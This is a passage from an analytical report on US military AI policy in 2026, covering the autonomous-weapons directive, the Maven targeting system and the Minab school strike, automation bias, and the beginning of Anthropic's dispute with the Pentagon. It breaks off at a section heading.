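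A single fixed level of human judgement would work badly, because it would be too strict for a crew under missile attack or too lax for a team hunting a parked launcher. But Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate. A commander who sends drones into a square 10 kilometres across to attack tanks for an hour has plainly exercised some judgement. The same is true if the square is 100 kilometres across and the drones hunt for a week. The directive sets no limit on area or time beyond which reviewers must refuse approval.

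The directive also defines minimising failures loosely, as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and sets no number for what is acceptable. Officials could therefore loosen the policy a great deal without changing its text, by approving more systems.

### The January memo

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) on 9 January. In it he called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future", concluded that "speed wins", and told officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He did not define "imperfect alignment", but he probably meant that the Pentagon should tolerate models that sometimes misbehave. He did not estimate either risk.

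Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to agree with suppliers on a schedule that allows deployment of the newest models within 30 days of public release. He also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, alongside contracting and hiring. In a speech that month, he said the Pentagon would treat such barriers as "operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo also put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, a demand at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

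Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09, so it is unclear whether the board can waive the directive's reviews. The directive is a policy, not a statute, which suggests that the board can. But under the directive's own waiver procedure, only the deputy secretary can waive the reviews, and only for "urgent military need".

The under secretary for research and engineering set up the board and has also overseen the Pentagon's AI office since August 2025. The same official must approve each autonomous weapon before development, and is therefore responsible both for removing obstacles and for an approval requirement that is itself an obstacle.

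The 30-day target also conflicts with the directive's rules on retesting. The directive requires new tests when a weapon's software changes after its first operational tests, and a new senior review when its algorithms change substantially. If a weapon ran on a commercial model and was updated with every new release, its testers would have to repeat their tests several times a year.

Hegseth was writing about AI in general, however, and much of the memo concerns tools such as GenAI.mil, which gives chatbots to three million staff. Quick updates make sense there, since a wrong answer about a travel form does little harm and delaying an update leaves the old model's faults in place. But the memo applies the same maxim about speed to Agent Network, a project that covers battle decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target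 to striking it).

### Who is left to check

Under the directive, the Pentagon's operational test office oversees standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major programmes, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards, and decides what data programmes must collect once a weapon is in service. The Pentagon ordered deep cuts to the office's staff in May 2025. Its latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

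The armed services run many tests themselves, so testing will continue. But they also want the weapons, and the V-22 Osprey's programme manager put a funding deadline ahead of finishing the tests. A smaller independent office is less likely to catch such a decision.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found a similar shortage among the staff who promote responsible use of AI. By February 2026, three of the ten authorised posts were filled, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete.

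GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results. Six officials had identified risks in operational use, which may only mean that they had looked for them. More worryingly, four had project requirements that conflicted with the Pentagon's own principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

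Some of this began before Hegseth's memo. A council that coordinates responsible AI work stopped meeting in late 2024, under President Joe Biden and more than a year before the memo. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The council started meeting again in August 2025, but AI office staff told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation. By 22 October 2026, the Pentagon had not carried out GAO's recommendations.

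### The April doctrine and Robert Work's condition

The joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without publishing it, and Bloomberg described the contents in an article carried by NDTV. A new chapter describes an expected move from today's practice of keeping a human in the loop to systems with a human on the loop. It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

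The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output, and it leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It does not exempt any weapon from Directive 3000.09. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, not the future that the new chapter covers.

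Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, had set a stricter condition, which was that adversaries had to adopt autonomous weapons first and put American forces at a disadvantage. According to the Congressional Research Service, other senior officials have similarly said that the United States might be compelled to develop such weapons if competitors chose to.

The doctrine weakens this condition in two ways. It refers to adversaries' advances in AI generally, which could include faster analysis of satellite images as well as autonomous weapons. It also gives the speed of warfare as a separate reason, which could apply even if no adversary had built an autonomous weapon. The wording is still conditional, but an American planner could reasonably decide that China's general progress in AI already meets the condition.

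Its drafters also expect AI to "increase the tempo of operations". If they are right, American software will help create the fast warfare that they give as a reason for full autonomy. This would be a feedback loop of the kind Kilian described, but so far it is only a forecast.

Military planning is not always a response to a rival's latest move. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on exercises and war games. Planners also have to prepare for unlikely scenarios. But a Chinese officer who reads Bloomberg's article cannot tell whether the Pentagon is preparing for a contingency or stating an intention, and has some reason to expect American autonomous weapons sooner. In the stag hunt between Arland and Besk, thinking the rival more likely to field a weapon was enough to make a cautious state field its own early.

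### The 90-day deadline

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. According to CSIS, no earlier version of the directive had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give each defence secretary a regular chance to relax them.

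The deadline was 3 September. According to RTVI, The Washington Post found that no new version had appeared by the end of that month. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* also describes the revision as unfinished. There was still no public sign of a new directive in early December. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, so members may hear of one before the public does.

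Trump's instructions suggest what a revision might emphasise. He asked for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and did not mention human judgement. The memorandum refers to human oversight only once, in a complaint that competitors use AI with little regard for it. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon could meet that definition without anyone approving its targets in advance.

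Even so, the memorandum puts more emphasis on testing than Hegseth did in January. It calls for reliable and controllable systems, holds commanders accountable, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI.

The complaint about competitors includes no named country or example. If it is accurate, it is still not clearly a reason to hurry. An army that neglects oversight may field its weapons sooner, but those weapons are also more likely to attack the wrong targets or be diverted by decoys.

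### The argument for speed

Hegseth compressed his case into a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Military AI is a race, and the side that adopts it faster gains an important advantage.
2. Delay therefore costs lives and weakens deterrence.
3. Testing, certification and review cause much of the delay.
4. Imperfect systems will do less harm than waiting for better ones.
5. So the Pentagon should remove or waive these requirements wherever the law allows.

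The war in Ukraine is the best evidence for treating military AI as a race. Drone crews and jammers there adapt to each other within months, so an army that updates slowly can find its equipment useless. Hegseth wanted American forces to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", much as drone units on both sides in Ukraine try to do. But he named no enemy in the January memo. He wrote that the United States already has a lead and that commercial innovation by American companies is driving the pace. If he is right, American forces are trying to keep up with those companies at least as much as with China.

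The claim about lives and deterrence is the strongest part of the case. A better air defence program protects soldiers from the day it arrives, and civilians may benefit too. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government held that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope AI will catch human mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps. And if slow adoption tempted an adversary to start a war, the deaths would far exceed those from most accidents. But nobody can observe the wars that deterrence prevented, so officials can easily overstate or understate its benefit.

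Suppose a new program would save five lives a month and full testing would take six months. Waiting would then mean 30 more deaths. If the untested program has a 5 per cent chance of a failure that kills 400 people, releasing it now would cause 20 deaths on average, so early release is better. If the chance is 10 per cent, the average rises to 40 deaths and waiting is better, provided that the tests would find the fault. The right decision depends on the chance of failure, and testing is the main way to estimate it, so a department that cuts testing to save time also loses the information it needs to judge whether early release is the better choice.

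Testing may not cause much of the delay. Some systems, such as the Fire Scout helicopter, spend years in trials, but Replicator missed its target mainly because of budgets, contracts and committees. Waiving a test would not help with problems like those, though the Barrier Removal Board may.

The Pentagon previously argued, in its 2022 plan, that responsible AI would speed up adoption because people hesitate to use systems they do not trust, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". That goes too far, since a weapon can be effective and still endanger civilians, but it is a good reply to anyone who sees testing only as a barrier.

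Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West dispute the claim that imperfect systems will do less harm than waiting. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that talk of an AI arms race leads people to abandon safety thresholds that engineers and governments have long accepted. A threshold is a level of risk above which someone must act. Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Experts would measure the risks, and society would decide how much to accept. Starr developed this approach during the nuclear arms race, which suggests that limits are possible despite rivalry.

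Hegseth's rule contains no such limit. If the risks of delay always outweigh those of imperfect alignment, a model is acceptable whether it fails one time in a thousand or one time in ten. Khlaaf and West add that careless adoption could weaken the United States militarily, because adversaries would exploit the faults.

Their historical comparison is only partly convincing. Starr's limit was for power stations, and governments accepted much greater dangers with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower, for example, gave commanders in Europe advance authority to use them. The two researchers also wrote before the January memo, and their main complaint was that AI companies were making decisions that belong to elected governments. Hegseth answers to an elected president, so that complaint does not apply to him in the same way. The lack of a threshold is the stronger objection. The Pentagon could meet it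 without abandoning speed, by publishing an acceptable failure rate for each kind of system and waiving tests only for systems already shown to meet that rate.

### Whether rivalry changed the rules

The timing of the change in American policy fits a change of government better than a change in China's weapons, which suggests that competition with China was not the main cause. The Pentagon was already worried about Chinese drones when it revised the directive in January 2023, and it kept both reviews. In his June memorandum, Trump complained about the "undue bureaucracy" of previous administrations as well as about competitors. Hegseth presented his version of responsible AI partly as a rejection of diversity policies, which have nothing to do with China.

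Rivalry probably still contributed. The Beijing parade took place four months before the January memo, and commercial AI had improved greatly since 2023, which made falling behind riskier. The memo also has a classified annex, which may discuss particular Chinese systems. Based on what is public, though, fear of rivals looks like one of several reasons for a change the administration wanted anyway.

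The resulting danger is only partly structural by the counterfactual test. The Pentagon could make an American program less likely to pick out the wrong building if it tested the program properly, whatever China did. American restraint would do less to prevent a clash between two fast automated forces, because a Chinese system could still misread an American one.

### The safeguards that remain

Directive 3000.09 is still in force as far as the public knows, and some newer rules add to it. Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon instruction has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions in the department's software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction also promotes AI as a way to deliver software faster, so officials can evidently pursue speed while requiring human review.

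Congress now requires the Pentagon to report every year, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Pentagon must also notify the defence committees within 30 days when it waives the directive, describing the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it expects the waiver to last (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). These laws give Congress information but no veto, and a weapon could be in use for weeks before the notice arrives. If the notice requirement covers only waivers under the directive's own procedure, the Pentagon might not have to notify the committees of a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board.

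The 2026 defence act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, a model released in February 2026 could be in use for 15 months before the assessment method is ready. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool with a few hundred operators could fall outside the requirement.

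Congress may go further in the defence act for 2027. The House draft would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or influences decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. These guidelines would begin to close the directive's gap on decision-support systems.

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft encourages the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons as much as possible but specifies what human judgement requires. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law. The Barrier Removal Board could not then waive the reviews, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements.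 The draft does not settle whether the deputy secretary could still waive them for urgent need. It also gives new work to the test office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut.

The committee's Republican majority accepted this language, which came largely from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Negotiators were still working on the final act in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Democrats won both chambers that month, and Reed is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If negotiators drop the language from this year's act, Reed will be well placed to try again.

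## The Maven targeting system and the Minab school strike

Directive 3000.09 does not cover stand-alone software that recommends targets, and the Pentagon's most important program of that kind is the Maven Smart System. American officers used it to plan the opening attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, when the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One target was a primary school in the southern town of Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

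### From sensor data to a recommended strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone footage with computer vision. Google worked on it until 2018, and the data analytics company Palantir later took over. In February 2024 an official at Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, says this was the first time the American military had publicly acknowledged using such algorithms in individual strikes.

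Besides searching video, Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). An officer can ask for a list of one type of target, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. For each target, Maven suggests which unit is best placed to strike, what munition to use and how to approach. After the strike, it reviews the damage reports and produces a new list. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems to do this.

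Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets, but Military Times reports that it ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Maven could combine data and assess damage before Claude was added.

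People make decisions at several points. In Defense One's outline, which follows The Economist's Shashank Joshi, a commander first asks for options. Intelligence staff then build a database of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders. A three-star commander usually gives final approval, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list, may have been mistaken* (2026). Maven is therefore a decision-support system with a human in the loop, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, says humans will always decide what to shoot and when.

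Maven's accuracy depends on the task. In Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, cited by Military Times, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven may have improved since then. The figures also have little bearing on Minab, where a military database had already mislabelled the building, so nobody needed software to recognise it.

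### A thousand targets in a day

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, according to Klare. That is about 340 a day, so the first day's total was roughly three times the average.

Software was only one reason for this tempo. The United States had been drawing up plans and target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and it had the missiles and aircraft to hit 1,000 targets. But Maven did speed up the preparation of proposed target lists, cutting much of the work from hours in earlier conflicts to several minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

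A higher tempo can increase mistakes because the military attacks more places and checks each one less. Suppose that one proposed target in 500 is really a civilian building, and that reviewers with enough time catch nine in ten of these errors. Of 13,000 proposed targets, 26 would be wrong and reviewers would miss two or three. If they are rushed and catch only half, they would miss 13. The numbers are invented to illustrate how a military can kill more civilians by mistake even if its data and software are no worse than before.

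### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images analysed by The New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. Reuters found that the school also had its own website.

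The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Centcom's own intelligence staff. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA's data still labelled the building as a military target when Centcom's officers used that data to set the coordinates for the strike.

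An American analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*). If so, the failure was worse than missing a note about new walls.

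Engineers built the database in the 1980s, and staff still enter much of the data by hand, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff had reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

The shortened preparation made a late correction less likely. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time to finalise the targets. The New Indian Express, also citing Bloomberg, reports that the collapse of negotiations with Iran had shortened the schedule and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. At each human review, confidence that the site was military remained high.

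Centcom reviewed its targets before the attack, but it is unclear whether the command also used an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind each target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder.

### The missing civilian-protection staff

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, largely in response to a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed an aid worker and nine relatives. About 200 people eventually worked on it, according to ProPublica. Before a campaign, they were supposed to map where civilians lived and worked, and to update the no-strike list.

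Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismantled most of this work in 2025. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the cuts removed roughly 90 per cent of the staff across several teams, leaving fewer than 20. Cooper confirmed to Congress that Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one (UPI, 2026). ProPublica reported that Centcom refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which coordinated the work, lost about two-thirds of its staff, according to the Department of War's annual report (2026).

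Congress had required the Pentagon by law to have such a centre. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that law, Army Times reported in *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). A year later, the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires. A spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final decisions were pending and that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm.

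No one from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never mandatory.

It is uncertain whether a review would have helped. A full team might well have found the school's website. But Wes Bryant, who worked at the centre from 2024, told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was already known to be out of date when he was there. The backlog therefore predated the cuts, which stopped the work of updating the list. Critics of the civilian-harm programme had argued that more oversight could make commanders hesitate, and that the laws of war and normal targeting procedures already protected civilians, though the normal procedures failed at Minab.

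### The strike and the count of the dead

Teachers at the school learned on the morning of 28 February that bombs were falling on Tehran, and began calling parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike came at around 10:45, but one father told the Washington Post he was waiting outside when the first missile hit at about 11:20. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk missiles struck the school and its grounds. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings in the wider compound but could not establish how many munitions hit the school.

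Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. In April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media settled on 168, while Iranian officials told The New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died. The lower figures are probably closer to the true number because they come with names or a detailed breakdown.

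### An inquiry that remains unpublished

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. It gave the inquiry to a general from outside Centcom, who submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent. Centcom then held on to the report. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that it would not come out before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru, summarising an article in The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given the cause of the strike. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the Kabul strike and explain what happened.

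President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to another agency, to the software or to Hegseth's cuts. The officials agree that the database entry was outdated, and satellite images confirm that the site had changed. Their claims about the effects of haste and reliance on AI are harder to check without the report.

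The House's draft defence act for 2027 would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, and it could delay the report by keeping the investigation open, even if the provision became law.

### Whether Maven was at fault

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

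Early reports supported this view. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably an ordinary human mistake in wartime. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited sources, including former military officials, who said that people had compiled the target list over many years and missed the changes to the building. He argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

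A similar error happened in 1999, long before Maven. The CIA gave the American military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because it had used outdated maps. The resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The New York Times noted that the planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

Bloomberg's later account complicates the claim that people alone were responsible. Officials involved in the investigation said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know where this expectation came from. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

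If this is right, the software worked as designed but still made the error less likely to be caught, because officers who thought Maven was checking the intelligence had less reason to check it themselves. Both Palantir and its critics could then be correct, since a program can contribute to a disaster when its users misunderstand what it does.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can lead a person to follow bad advice, for example by approving a target that the software wrongly recommends, or to miss a problem because the software gave no warning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, found both mistakes in a simulated flight task. Participants with an automated aid missed more of the events that the aid failed to flag than participants who had no aid. The reported expectation that Maven would flag stale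 intelligence would lead people to miss it in the same way when Maven gave no warning.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice that they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI system.

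Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability.

Officers who use Maven every day but have never seen how its data reaches the screen might resemble the middle group. However, the participants were members of the public judging pictures, with no lawyer or commander to answer to. Professional training could reduce the bias, while fatigue and a long queue of targets could increase it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on AI might make them trust AI too much. They would need to learn in detail what their own system does not check.

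Overconfident software would make this worse. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence, according to Military Times. An officer who saw only the confidence figure would have had little reason to check the program's results.

### Accident, misuse or structural failure

The strike was an accident in the ordinary sense, because there is no public evidence that anyone involved knew the building was a school, and killing the pupils gave the United States no military advantage. The strike fits the narrower definition of accident risk less well, because Maven is not known to have malfunctioned. The system that behaved in an unintended way was the whole targeting process, including its databases and staff.

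The case for classing the strike as misuse rests on recklessness. Under the laws of war, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do so and that this "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reported. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times. In his resolution to impeach Hegseth, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie linked the strike to the cuts in civilian protection.

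This reading accounts for two choices that the word "accident" leaves out. Hegseth chose to remove people whose job was to prevent such errors, and commanders chose not to consult those who remained. But it is not yet clear that either choice caused the school to be hit, and the bad database entry dated from well before Hegseth took office.

The structural explanation for the strike is weaker than the speed of the campaign might suggest. Iran's ability to retaliate created pressure for a large first wave, since planners wanted to paralyse its forces before they could respond. Cooper praised AI for helping American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". That is a good reason to hurry when the target is a mobile missile launcher, but a poor one when it is a building that has stood in the same place for years. The United States also chose when to attack, and could have checked its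 fixed targets long before the final days. Dropping the school from the list would not have hurt the campaign and would have freed two missiles for other targets.

So there was hardly any trade-off between safety and performance for this building, and American restraint would have protected it whatever Iran did. By the counterfactual test, the failure was not structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. It was closer to the drift inside organisations that *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* describes, where small weaknesses add up to a disaster. The investigators blamed an accumulation of smaller decisions.

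Rivalry may still have contributed indirectly. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which concentrated more on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. Competition with larger powers may therefore have left fewer analysts to update the file on a small base in Minab. The Pentagon's general enthusiasm for speed, which Hegseth had set out in his memo seven weeks before the strike, also came partly from fear of falling behind. But neither influence explains why nobody moved the 2019 note into the right database.

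### The change that would have saved the school

Several different changes might have prevented the strike, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Change | Would it have prevented the strike? |
|---|---|
| The analyst's 2019 note reaches the main database | Very probably, since staff remove known schools from target lists |
| Staff must compare every fixed target with recent images and public maps | Probably, since the school's entrances and play areas were visible and it had a website |
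| A full civilian-harm team reviews the site | Possibly, but its no-strike list was already out of date |
| Planners have several more weeks | Uncertain, since earlier reviews had failed to correct the entry |
| Centcom plans the attack without Maven | Uncertain, since the false entry would have remained, but staff might have chosen fewer targets or checked them more carefully |

Correcting the database entry was the measure most likely to have saved this school. Albergotti's military sources said that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. But the correction would not have protected any other building with an outdated entry. A compulsory check of every fixed target would have been nearly as likely to save the school and would also have reduced the risk elsewhere. The United States could have introduced this check without an agreement with any rival.

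The Pentagon has since moved in this direction, partly by relying on Maven more. Centcom, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, though it still cannot correct the official database. Centcom has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets. A person familiar with the new software told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

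These changes should help, but they also give officers good reason to expect Maven to flag problems, an expectation that was previously unfounded. Officers may then treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound. The Pentagon could test for this by planting false entries in training exercises and counting how many get past the software and its users.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel had used software to produce targets faster before the Iran war. Its Gospel system recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine later produced 100 in a day.

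In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army's Lavender system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that some of them spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence.

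If the officers' account is accurate, the Israeli army knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and accepted the error rate. That made Lavender riskier in one important respect than Maven's use at Minab, where the Americans who approved the school as a target believed their information was correct. In both cases a person formally made the decision, but a faster supply of targets left less time to question each one. Hamas had no comparable software for Israel to keep up with, so an AI race does not explain the pace of Israel's targeting any better than it explains the American pace.

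### What other governments may conclude

Competition between states could matter more after the war than it did before the strike, because every government has now seen how quickly the United States can attack. The United States reportedly hit more targets in the first four days than it had in six months against the Islamic State, according to Nimra Javed's *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Javed expects states that adopt such software to want more missiles and drones, because they will need weapons to hit a longer list of targets. Javed also expects states that fear the software to want more mobile launchers, decoys and spare communication links so that some of their forces survive.

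Both predictions are plausible, but the public evidence for them is thin. Javed does not identify a government that has changed its plans because of Maven. The main example is the US Navy's request for a 1,200 per cent increase in Tomahawk production after the war. Javed acknowledges no evidence that targeting software caused the request, and a navy that has fired much of its stock would want to replace it anyway.

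Some adoption also began too early to be a response to the campaign. In April 2025, ten months before the war, NATO announced that it had bought its own version of Maven. Five people told the Washington Post that Israel was also using Maven during the war. The clearest reactions to the campaign have come from the United States itself. In March the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme and ordered all the armed services to adopt it by September. In May it signed agreements with seven AI companies to put their systems on classified networks.

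The evidence of a reaction abroad would be stronger if a government cited the Iran campaign as a reason for dispersing its launchers or letting local commanders fire without waiting for orders. Neighbours would worry most about local commanders having that authority, because a state that expects to lose its headquarters in the first hours of a war has a reason to shoot early.

Governments could also learn from the war that hitting many targets quickly does not ensure that a campaign achieves its aims. Joshi credited the American campaign with "operational excellence" but saw no mechanism linking the targets to the war's wider aims. By November, Trump was considering new strikes to stop Iran from rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes, according to 72news.ru, so hitting thirteen thousand targets had evidently not resolved the problem. A rival that notices this may invest in surviving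 attacks and rebuilding before it tries to match Maven's speed.

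## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

In spring 2018, several thousand employees of Google, Maven's first major supplier, signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull out of the project, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google decided not to renew its contract, which ran until March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. Palantir took over in 2019, so Google's exit did not stop Maven. It may have delayed the Pentagon, but no public estimate of the delay exists.

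Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change in a blog post, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Rivalry between states was part of the stated reason, but Google also had a commercial motive. Five months later, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

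By February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were openly disputing limits on the use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Two lawsuits have made much of the negotiation public, so this case is better than Google's for testing whether one supplier's restraint lowers a risk or only changes the supplier.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

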